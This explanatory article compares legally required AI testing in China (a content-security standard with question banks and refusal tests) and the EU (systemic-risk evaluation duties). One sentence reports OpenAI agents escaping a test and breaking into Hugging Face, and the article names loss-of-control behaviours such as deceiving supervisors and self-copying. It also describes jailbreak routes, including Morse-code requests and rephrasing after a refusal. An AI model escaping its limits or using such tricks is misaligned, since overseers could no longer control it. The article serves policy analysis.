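# Content Security or Catastrophic Capability: What Laws in China, the EU and the US Make AI Developers Test For

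## What a legally required AI test can look for

China, the European Union and several US states now require some AI developers to assess their products for risk. China's main requirement dates from 2023 and covers AI services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. Providers must assess these services before launch, mostly for output that might discriminate, violate other people's rights or contain political content that the authorities prohibit. The EU and the US states require developers of the most powerful models to assess whether a model could help cause mass harm or escape human control.

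A legislature could require a chatbot's developer to test whether the chatbot will produce forbidden content, or instead whether it could help someone do something catastrophic. Even if the developer ran both tests on the same model, it would learn little about one result from the other.

Testing for forbidden output serves content security, the aim of keeping prohibited or harmful content out of a model's training data and outputs. In China, an answer that incites people to overthrow the state or recommends hiring men over women would breach content security. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026; the Basic Requirements) lists subversion and gender discrimination among its 31 risks. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated it from the national standard behind China's assessment.

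A catastrophic capability is a model ability that could contribute to mass casualties or very large damage. Examples include guiding an amateur through producing a pathogen and breaking into a power grid's control systems. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the four categories that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation.

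Prohibited content and dangerous capability sometimes overlap. A recipe for a nerve agent is prohibited almost everywhere, and it is also evidence that the model has a dangerous capability. But a small, outdated model can produce slurs while being no use to a chemist, and a very capable model with thorough safety training can give almost no bad answers to a thousand provocative questions.

### What a refusal proves

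A content test samples a model's answers. The tester asks the model questions that are likely to draw out bad answers, and people or a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) mark each answer as acceptable or not. If 60 answers out of 1,000 are bad, the share of acceptable answers, known in the Chinese standard as the qualified rate, is 94 percent. The questions may be provocative, but the model is tested in its ordinary state, with its safety training in place.

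China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. A set of sample test questions, which one of the standard's drafting bodies helped to write, puts that subject under "undermining national unity". Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 returned stock text about government support for ethnic cultures and named no programme. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some, among similar official language. The first two answers are useless to the person asking, but a tester using those sample questions would have no reason to mark them down.

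An outright refusal also counts as clean if the question called for one. The Chinese standard requires a second set of questions that the model ought to answer, and refusing one of these counts as a fault. In both cases, refusal is the behaviour the tester set out to observe.

A refusal can hide a dangerous capability from a tester. Capability evaluations focus on what a system can and cannot do, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a model declines 95 of 100 questions about making a nerve agent and answers the other five correctly. Its 95 percent refusal rate looks reassuring, but the tester doesn't know how many of the declined questions it could have answered, and the five correct answers suggest that it could have answered some. Refusals can also fail when a request takes an unusual form. *The Singapore Consensus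 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, a weakness discovered only after release. Users can also try to train the refusals out of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify.

Capability testers therefore put much of their effort into elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. According to OpenAI's safety framework, as reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company tests at the highest capability settings, with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). It uses a version of the model with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals", which may mean preparing a separate variant. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the test should include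 fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, because an adversary could do the same. The EU's Code of Practice similarly requires developers who sign it to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

The institute notes that some developers report "pass@5" results in their CBRN tests, meaning that a model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in five tries. A model with a 20 percent chance of success on each independent try will pass about 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The 20 percent figure is more useful for content security because it describes what users will ordinarily meet. The 67 percent figure is closer to the danger from a person trying to build a weapon, who can ask five times and keep the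 best answer, at least if that person can tell which answer is the good one.

Even after all this effort, a negative result is weak evidence. A success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the tester did not find the right prompt or tool. OpenAI's framework therefore treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. The *Singapore Consensus* goes further, saying that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". Legislators can write a pass mark for a content test fairly easily, but writing one for the absence of an ability is much harder.

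Researchers call what a system tends to do its propensity, and a content test is in effect a propensity test. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) warns that evaluators often confuse propensity with capability, or with the mechanisms that produce refusals. Laws aimed at catastrophe must also take some account of propensity. In a weapons or hacking case, the user supplies the intent, and the model's ability is the main unknown. Loss of control may involve no malicious user, so the tester needs to know both whether a model could evade its operators and whether it is inclined to.

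### One Chinese word for safety and security

Comparison across languages is also difficult because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". In English, *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (Center for AI Policy, 2025) explains, "safety" means preventing harm in general, while "security" is used when there is an adversary. Only the context shows which one a Chinese author means. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that *anquan* in Chinese policy texts can refer to extreme risks from AI, the cybersecurity of models, or the control of politically sensitive content. When he cannot tell which is meant, he translates it as "safety/security".

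Other translators choose either "safety" or "security" for the Chinese term. The Basic Requirements gives its own English title as "Basic security requirements". CSET changed this to "safety", reasoning that the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate abuse. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee that drafted the standard, used "safety" in the English title of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* but "security" in the framework's first principle. CSET's reasoning is fair, but an English reader who associates "AI safety" with engineered pandemics and runaway systems will get the wrong idea of a standard whose list of risks opens with subversion of state power. CSET says more bluntly in its introduction to *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, a related Chinese draft, that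 the term covers physical safety, the prevention of disinformation, and censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule.

This ambiguity has led to disagreement about what Chinese companies have promised. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI *anquan* that included a commitment to testing. Scott Singer, also at Carnegie, took it as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers agree on the need to guard against catastrophic risks. The China Media Project disputes this, noting that ten of the seventeen had contributed to the Basic Requirements, which put political content first. The overlap is some evidence for the Project's view, but a company that helped write a content standard can also worry about biological weapons.

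The word *anquan* alone does not show which kind of risk is meant, so Sheehan looks at the surrounding text. In July 2024 the Party leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The clause appeared in a passage on disaster prevention, food and drug safety and biosecurity, and the document dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. Sheehan concludes that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though he could not say which.

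### Six questions for every regime

The list of risks and the testing method show what a test looks for better than a title does. Six questions can help readers compare legal regimes that use different terms.

1. What must the test look for? This is the object of assessment, and it is separate from how strict the test is. A regulator can enforce a content test without mercy and learn nothing about weapons.
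2. Whom does the rule cover? For content security the size of the audience matters, so a mediocre chatbot with millions of users is a natural target and a powerful model inside a laboratory is not. For catastrophic capability it is nearly the reverse.
3. Who does the testing? It may be the developer, an outside firm or a public body. The developer knows the model best and has the most to lose from a bad result.
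4. When does it happen? Forbidden output does little harm until the public can read it, which makes the eve of launch a sensible moment for a content test. Someone could steal or misuse a dangerous model before then. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), GPAI being general-purpose AI, accordingly describes evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle".
5. What counts as passing? Some rules set a number. Others leave the developer to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and then much depends on who can challenge that judgement.
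6. What follows from failure? The authorities might block the launch, impose a fine or demand more safeguards, or the developer might only have to publish what it found. An easy test that stands between a company and its market can change more than a demanding one with no consequences.

### How China came to regulate first

China had binding rules on AI before the EU or the United States, largely because its regulators addressed one use of AI at a time. In *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville, 2024), Sheehan says the regulators "started from a problem as they saw it". The EU, by contrast, set out to write one law for most AI systems.

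Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traces China's rules on recommendation algorithms to 2017, when the Party moved against ByteDance over news feeds whose algorithms decided what people read. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, was the main author of the rules, which appeared in December 2021 and took effect in March 2022. Some provisions had little to do with speech, such as protections for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. But the rules also created a registry for algorithms able to influence public opinion or mobilise people. Developers of such algorithms had to file details of how they trained and deployed them, along with a self-assessment of their *anquan*. According to Sheehan, these early assessments were meant to stop the spread of content that was politically sensitive or that infringed citizens' economic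 and social rights.

Officials next turned to synthetic media because they worried about deepfakes. The rules they issued on 25 November 2022 required providers to label synthetic content that might mislead the public and to file with the same registry. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. The new rules technically covered most generative AI online, but the CAC judged them insufficient because a label is much less useful on chatbot text than on a fake video.

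In April 2023 the CAC published a draft regulation for generative AI. It would have required providers to ensure that training data and output were "true and accurate", which no developer of a language model could guarantee. Scholars and companies debated the draft in public, and officials concerned about growth and competition with the United States objected to it within the government. The final version, the Interim Measures, was published in July and took effect in August 2023. It was considerably milder and applied only to services offered to the public.

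China regulated AI mainly to control information. Sheehan calls global leadership in AI regulation only a "nice-to-have" for Beijing, and reports that Chinese policy analysts had hoped to learn from the EU's AI Act before writing their own rules. In October 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) still described politically sensitive content as the core driver of China's binding AI regulations. Because of this focus on content, chatbots came under an online content regulator and the filing and self-assessment system it had first built for news feeds.

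## China's pre-launch content test

Chinese chatbot providers' duty to test comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a 24-article regulation. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued it with six other agencies, including the ministries of education and public security. Article 4 lists the content that a service must not generate and the rights that it must not infringe. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the rules that already applied to recommendation algorithms.

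Neither Article 4 nor Article 17 of the Interim Measures sets a pass mark. Article 4 calls for "effective measures" against discrimination, and Article 17 refers providers to "relevant state provisions" for the assessment. A company that read only the Interim Measures would know that its chatbot must not incite subversion, but not how many test questions to ask it or how many bad answers would mean failure.

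Those numbers are in the Basic Requirements, formally the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The government issued the standard on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. It was developed from a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, which required providers to assess their services and submit the report when they filed. The 2025 standard is also meant to support filing, as well as registration, testing and evaluation.

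Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that Chinese national standards marked GB are mandatory in the areas they cover, while those marked GB/T, like the Basic Requirements, are only recommended, and no authority can enforce them as law. Regulators and companies nonetheless widely use GB/T standards to judge whether a service complies with the law.

The standard has force because a provider covered by Article 17 must file before launch, and officials need a way to judge whether its assessment is good enough. The provider could in principle show by another method that its service is safe, but it would have to persuade officials who already have the standard's numbers to go by. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer for the newsletter ChinaTalk based on the May 2024 draft, Bit Wise calls compliance necessary but not sufficient for approval.

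Large developers helped draft the standard, so they knew about the tests in advance. The roughly forty drafting organisations included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, as well as universities, the national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

### Who has to file

The Interim Measures cover only generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, so companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering such a service are exempt. The Measures therefore require no filing from a bank whose chatbot serves only its own staff, a laboratory with an unreleased model, however capable, or a Chinese company whose app serves only users abroad.

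Open-weight models also fall partly outside the rules. Article 22 of the Interim Measures defines a provider as an organisation or individual that uses generative AI to provide services, including through a programmable interface. A developer that only posts its weights for download generates no content for anyone, so on this wording the release alone does not trigger an assessment. The duty arises when the developer or someone else runs the model as a public service in the mainland, so a company that releases weights and also runs a public chatbot there has to file only the chatbot.

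This gap is tolerable for content security, because most people use a chatbot through an app or website that someone has to file. It would be more serious in a law about catastrophic capability, because users can retrain a downloaded model.

The Interim Measures do not define "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization", and regulators seem to read the terms broadly enough to cover phone assistants, which have less to do with public opinion than a news feed does. *人工智能月刊* (2026), the monthly AI bulletin of the law firm 植德律师事务所 (Merits & Tree), reports that the CAC announced in July 2026 that seven generative AI services running directly on mobile phones had completed the filing.

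Applications that call an already filed model through an interface only register with a local regulator. The CAC calls this process registration, and it is simpler than the national filing that the service behind them goes through. If a service from abroad breaks Chinese rules, the Interim Measures allow the CAC to have other bodies use "technical measures" against it, which could include blocking it.

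For a time, it was unclear whether a Chinese provider could build on a foreign model. The technical document of February 2024 instructed providers that used another company's foundation model to choose one already on file. Bit Wise reports that some readers took this as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama 3, while some Chinese lawyers thought a provider could still get approval after enough fine-tuning. The drafters removed the clause in May 2024, and the final standard does not contain it.

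### The 31 risks

Appendix A of the Basic Requirements sorts its 31 risks into five groups, which follow the five numbered points of Article 4 in order. The appendix therefore in effect breaks Article 4 down into things a tester can look for. The last column below shows the number of risks in each group multiplied by the minimum number of test questions the standard sets for each risk.

| Group | Risks | What they cover | Minimum test questions |
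|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 8 | Subversion; harm to national security, interests or image; separatism and social instability; terrorism and extremism; ethnic hatred; violence and pornography; false and harmful information; other content banned by law | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, business ethics, trade secrets, unfair competition, other | 100 |
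| Other people's rights | 7 | Physical or mental health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information, other | 140 |
| Reliability in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content; content too unreliable to help the user | 40 |

Bit Wise concludes from the draft that political censorship is the standard's "bottom line", and good evidence supports this. The keyword library that providers must build has to cover only the first two groups, with at least 200 keywords for each risk under socialist core values and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The questions a model must refuse come from the same two groups.

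But most of the 31 risks on the list are not political. Twenty-three lie outside the core-values group, and that group also includes terrorism, pornography and ethnic hatred, which platforms in many countries remove too. The minimum number of test questions is slightly higher for discrimination than for core values.

Several of the other risks reflect ordinary Chinese law. In a case about the character Ultraman, a Hangzhou court held that an AI platform could share liability for copyright infringement if it profited from the infringement and failed to take reasonable precautions. The Beijing Internet Court ruled against an AI companion app that had used a person's name and likeness without permission. In a defamation case over false output from an AI search function, the court did not accept the model's tendency to make things up as a defence. Legal 500, which summarises these rulings, finds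 that the courts have mostly applied existing law to AI rather than creating new doctrines.

None of the 31 risks explicitly covers weapons, the ability to carry out cyberattacks or loss of control, although the technical document of February 2024 contained a clause on such long-term dangers. Some entries could still apply to related answers. Bomb-making instructions, for example, could count as promoting terrorism, endangering someone's health or breaking another law, but the tester would be judging only the answer that the model gave.

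The standard's cybersecurity provisions concern attacks on the model. Providers must audit the code they use, look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and watch for users who try to manipulate the model or steal data. A provider could meet all of these provisions with a model that is very good at breaking into other people's computers.

The two reliability risks apply to sensitive uses such as medical information, psychological counselling and financial services. One covers content that is "grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception". The standard gives the tester no rule for choosing between scientific knowledge and mainstream perception when they disagree.

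### One filing, step by step

Suppose a company wants to launch a text chatbot that answers in Chinese and English. Its testing has to start with the training data, long before the chatbot exists.

Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, a data seller or an open dataset, the company checks a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the company must not collect from that source. The phrase covers 29 of the 31 risks, all except those about reliability. After collecting the data, the company checks it again with the same limit.

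The company must also keep records of where the data came from. It needs a licence for open datasets. For purchased data, it needs a contract and a commitment from the seller on source and quality. It may not use pages from websites that disallow automated crawlers. To use personal information, it needs the consent of the people concerned or another legal basis. If it uses foreign data, it must combine that data "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard sets no ratio.

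The company then filters what remains and checks the result twice. People read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which 96 percent must be clean. Software checks at least 10 percent of the collection, and 98 percent of that sample must be clean. Bit Wise reports that Chinese industry analysts call this approach "safe in, safe out", meaning that a model that has never seen unwanted content should not produce any. This is optimistic, because a model can combine harmless facts into a prohibited answer.

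Next, the company needs people to label examples for fine-tuning. It must train and test these annotators, and no one may review an item they labeled. The standard allows spot checks of labels that teach the model to do its job, but requires a reviewer to approve every label meant to make its answers safer.

Next, the company needs test material: a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, updated at least weekly, and a question bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly. The questions must cover both of the chatbot's languages. The minimums for individual risks account for only 2,500 of the keywords and 1,130 of the questions. The company can distribute the rest as it likes, so it has considerable freedom to decide how hard its own test will be.

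The company can then question the model. People mark the answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the bank, and software marks the answers to a separate draw of at least 1,000. The qualified rate must reach 90 percent each time, so a model asked exactly 1,000 questions can give up to 100 bad answers and still pass. The rate pools all 31 risks, so a bad answer about subversion counts the same as one about trade secrets.

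The 90 percent mark and the 96 percent mark for training data measure different things, so the lower figure is not necessarily more lenient. The question bank targets the 31 risks directly, while much ordinary training text has nothing to do with them.

The Basic Requirements define model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any further processing, so a filter outside the model should not help it pass the test. Many providers do use filters once the service is running. Some have built systems that replace problematic answers in real time, and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, is reportedly a leader in this, according to the news site The Decoder.

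Meeting the 90 percent mark does not make the remaining 10 percent legal. The Interim Measures prohibit that content outright and make the provider responsible for it as a producer of online information. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also warn users who use the service for illegal activities, or limit or suspend their access.

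### Why refusing too much is also a failure

A chatbot that declined every awkward question would probably earn a high qualified rate, but it would be useless. To prevent this, the standard adds two more question banks of at least 500 questions each.

One bank holds questions that the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks under core values and discrimination. The other holds questions that it must answer. The company draws at least 300 questions from each bank. If it draws exactly 300 from each, the model must refuse at least 285 from the first bank and no more than 15 from the second to pass.

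The questions a model must answer cover subjects close to the forbidden ones. The standard lists China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, along with gender, age, occupation and health. It requires at least 20 questions on each. A filter that blocked every mention of ethnic groups would stop incitement to ethnic hatred, but it would also stop a schoolchild's question about a group's traditional festival. The second refusal test detects such filters.

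Regulators probably also want the chatbot to talk about these subjects in an approved way. Over-refusal on cooking or car repair would annoy users just as much, but the standard requires no questions about either. The Interim Measures encourage generated content that is "positive, healthy, and uplifting", and a chatbot can't provide such content about China's history if it refuses every question on the subject.

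The two kinds of question can differ only slightly. The China Media Project asked three chatbots for Uyghur exchange programmes. That request counts as a risky question in a benchmark by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which is listed first among the standard's drafters. But a question about Uyghur music or food would fit easily among the questions on culture and ethnicity that a model must answer.

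A provider of a specialised model may leave out subjects unrelated to its product, but it must then move them to the bank of questions to refuse. For example, a tax adviser's chatbot need not answer questions about the Tang dynasty if it reliably refuses them.

All of these tests consist of single questions and answers. Bit Wise notes that the draft did not require red teaming, in which testers try to break a model's safeguards. In the explainer's invented example, a model refuses a direct question about the Tiananmen Square protests but answers when the user claims to be studying how foreign media spread misinformation about them. The final standard's test method still relies on question banks.

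According to Bit Wise, this trick would probably not work on the Chinese chatbots then on the market. Services usually end the conversation after a refusal, so users have little chance to rephrase, and a separate Chinese standard on machine learning covers resistance to attacks. Even so, passing the test shows how a model responds to a user who asks once, not to one who rephrases after a refusal.

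### Who runs the tests

The provider can run the tests itself or hire an outside firm it chooses. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that essentially no one had hired a firm, so the company usually writes the questions, puts them to its own model and marks the answers. It must submit the question bank, the keyword list and the annotation rules with its application, so officials can check whether the test is too easy.

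Officials also get access to the model before launch to run their own tests, and may ask questions quite unlike those in the standard. Providers apply through their local cyberspace office, which can demand more than the published numbers. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, reports that provincial offices often want higher scores. It advises clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000 and to show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent (291 out of 300). NetEase benefits if compliance looks hard, but it also needs its clients to pass, so its advice is probably a fair guide to what officials were accepting in 2024.

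The process can be slow. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou described months of tests and much trial and error, according to The Decoder, and similar waits delayed some early Chinese launches. This is one employee's account, and companies that have already filed several models presumably move faster than first-time filers.

The Decoder also reports that a laboratory at Fudan University gave ByteDance's chatbot a "safety compliance rate" of 66.4 percent and OpenAI's GPT-4o 7.1 percent. The laboratory used its own test, so ByteDance's score does not mean that the chatbot would have failed the official assessment. The gap between the two models is more informative, because GPT-4o was one of the strongest models of its time and had extensive safety training, but OpenAI had not trained it to follow Chinese content rules.

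By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC added 446 of them that year, and local regulators had registered another 435 applications that run on filed models. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records 48 more filings in January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's entry for March and April (2026) adds 72. Together, these sources give totals of 868 filed services and 530 registered applications by the end of April.

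A single local office can handle a large share of this work. The Beijing municipal government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reports that the capital accounts for more than 200 models, or 30 percent of the national total.

The 868 successful filings show that even small companies can pass the test. But the figures count only completed filings, so they don't show how many applicants failed, gave up or toned down their product to pass.

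### Penalties and enforcement

The Interim Measures set no fines of their own. Under Article 21, regulators first apply the penalties in existing laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the company refuses, or if the case is serious, regulators must order it to suspend the service, which is probably the penalty that matters most to a company that depends on its chatbot for income. The police can impose penalties for public security violations, and crimes go to the courts.

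China amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, putting provisions on AI in a national statute for the first time, according to Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China*. The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and security supervision. It creates no detailed duties for companies, according to Legal 500, but it gives regulators a statutory basis for more specific rules. The duty to test a chatbot still comes from the Interim Measures, which rank below a statute.

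That may change. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan calls for faster work on a comprehensive AI law, although the government has published no official draft. Legal 500 also expects higher penalties for failing to file.

The CAC stepped up enforcement in 2026. In April it began a nationwide campaign against unlawful AI applications. The campaign's targets included services that had not filed, weak security review, poor control of training data, missing labels on AI-generated content and the spread of false or harmful information. In June the CAC opened a platform where the public can report violations. By July, according to 植德律师事务所, the first phase of the campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million items of illegal information.

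The 14,000 figure is about ten times the number of services and applications that had filed or registered by the end of April. Unless the CAC counted many products more than once, most of those it acted against were not on its lists. Some of them may have had no duty to file, and the total combines several kinds of violation. The figure is evidence that the CAC acts on a large scale, mostly against products outside the filing system, but it is much weaker evidence of how strictly officials treat the big developers whose models have passed.

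CSET, in the introduction to its translation of the Basic Requirements, doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures, and mentions the Chinese industry's "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration." The final version gives more detailed procedures than the draft for keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has permission. A company rushing to release its next model has a strong incentive to skip those procedures.

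The doubt applies much more to the data rules than to the output tests. An official can put a thousand questions to a chatbot and count the bad answers, but tracing the sources of billions of web pages is much harder. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on traceability and intellectual property are difficult to enforce. L-Squared, an anonymous technology worker in Beijing, argues that companies may train on data that break the rules and conceal this from the regulator. Article 19 of the Interim Measures lets officials demand an explanation of where the training data came from, but they would still need a way to check it.

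Developers have asked for a shift in the same direction. In April 2024 Alibaba argued for looser control of training data and more reliance on restricting outputs and on remedies after the fact. It wanted to keep firm limits only for national security, personal information and trade secrets. Alibaba's cloud company helped draft the final standard, which nevertheless kept detailed checks on data.

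The standard requires a provider to repeat its safety assessment after every "important" update but does not define "important". A provider that updates its model every few weeks can therefore decide for itself that most of the updates are minor.

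## The EU's duties for models with systemic risk

Under EU law, a developer's duty to test for catastrophic risks depends mainly on how capable its model is. The duty comes from the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which has a chapter on general-purpose models. These can do many kinds of task, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of most such models must meet only documentation and copyright requirements, but those whose models carry "systemic risk" have further duties.

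### Which models the Act covers

Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives the Act's definition of systemic risk, which has three parts. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

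The first part of the definition is the most restrictive. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the definition excludes harms that an older, weaker chatbot could cause just as well.

Capability is difficult to measure, so the Act uses the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated text from July 2026, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data would therefore take about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just over the threshold,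 while a model with half the parameters and the same data would fall below it.

Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the notice will often be due before training ends. A developer can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it presents no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

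The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data.

The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years, many of them far from the frontier. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better measure. A year later, the consolidated text still set it at 10²⁵.

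### What is law and what is voluntary

*Article 55* of the Act states the duties in a few lines. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, turns them into procedures. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its Safety and Security chapter, the only one of the three that deals with systemic risk.

| Subject | Binding under the Act | Added by the Code for signatories |
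|---|---|---|
| Testing | State-of-the-art evaluation, including documented adversarial testing | Open-ended tests, full elicitation, independent external evaluators in most cases |
| Risk | Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level | Four risks that every signatory must examine, risk tiers, a rule on when to stop |
| Incidents | Report serious incidents without undue delay | First reports within 2 to 15 days |
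| Security | Adequate protection of the model and its physical infrastructure | A stated list of attackers to defend against, with detailed measures |
| Reporting | Notify the Commission that the model meets the criteria | A safety framework and a report on each model |

The Act requires adversarial testing, such as red teaming, but doesn't specify which dangers to look for, how many attacks to try or what result is good enough.

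A company that does not adhere to the Code still has all the duties in the middle column. *Article 55* requires it either to follow a European harmonised standard or to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Code is therefore formally optional, like China's Basic Requirements, but following either document is the easiest way to satisfy a regulator that a company has met its mandatory duties.

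### The four named risks

Every signatory has to examine four risks for every model that the chapter covers, even if it thinks some of them remote.

The first risk is that a model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. It might let a person with little training do what used to take an expert, or let an expert do more damage. Testers therefore want to know what the model adds beyond what someone could learn from a search engine and textbooks.

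Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Developers test for abilities and tendencies that could lead to this, such as a model deceiving the people who supervise it, copying itself to another computer or resisting changes to its goals.

Cyber offence covers large and sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure. A model could contribute by finding weaknesses in software, writing code to exploit them or running an attack with little human help. The categories can overlap. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, using offensive cyber skills outside the limits their developer had set.

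Harmful manipulation is the use of a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, for example through persuasion, deception or messages tailored to each target. It is the only one of the four risks that concerns people's beliefs.

### One model, from framework to incident report

Imagine a developer that has signed the Code and is training a model well above the compute threshold.

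The developer first needs a safety framework, a document that explains how it will assess risks and decide whether they are acceptable. The framework must be final within four weeks of the notice to the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It must also include the developer's estimate of when it will build a model more dangerous than any it already has. The developer must send an unredacted copy within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows what such a document could look like for an imaginary developer.

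During training, the developer runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after using a certain amount of compute. It must complete the full assessment before release.

The developer begins the assessment with a list of risks, which always includes the four named ones and any others it finds through a structured search. The developer then writes scenarios for each risk. One might describe how a small group without a biologist could use the model to grow a pathogen, and which steps the model would help with.

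The developer then evaluates the model's capabilities and propensities. The Code lists possible methods, including question sets, red-teaming and "human uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Some testing must be open-ended, because a fixed list of questions covers only the dangers that somebody thought of. The developer uses the results and outside evidence, such as past incidents, to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate".

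Next comes the comparison with the developer's own risk tiers. For biological weapons, it might define three:

- The model gives no more help than a search engine.
- The model speeds up the work of a trained biologist.
- The model enables an untrained person to produce a known pathogen.

These tiers are invented, but real ones must also describe capabilities and be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not reached. The developer must leave a safety margin in case its testers failed to draw out the model's full ability or users get around the safeguards.

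If the developer judges all the risks acceptable, it may proceed. Otherwise it must withhold the model, restrict it or add safeguards, and then assess the risks again. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests counts as a safeguard if the refusals withstand attempts to break them, so reporting a high refusal rate isn't enough. The developer's report to the AI Office must compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have fully elicited the model's abilities.

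That report is due by the day of release, although a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to finish. It must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and what conditions would make that explanation no longer hold. It must also contain all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so officials can see some of what the testers saw. The developer generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

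Before release, the developer normally brings in independent evaluators. If it doesn't, its report must show that it met the Code's conditions for going without them. After release, it must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. The developer can be exempt from providing access after release if the model is similar to one already judged safe.

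If something goes wrong, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
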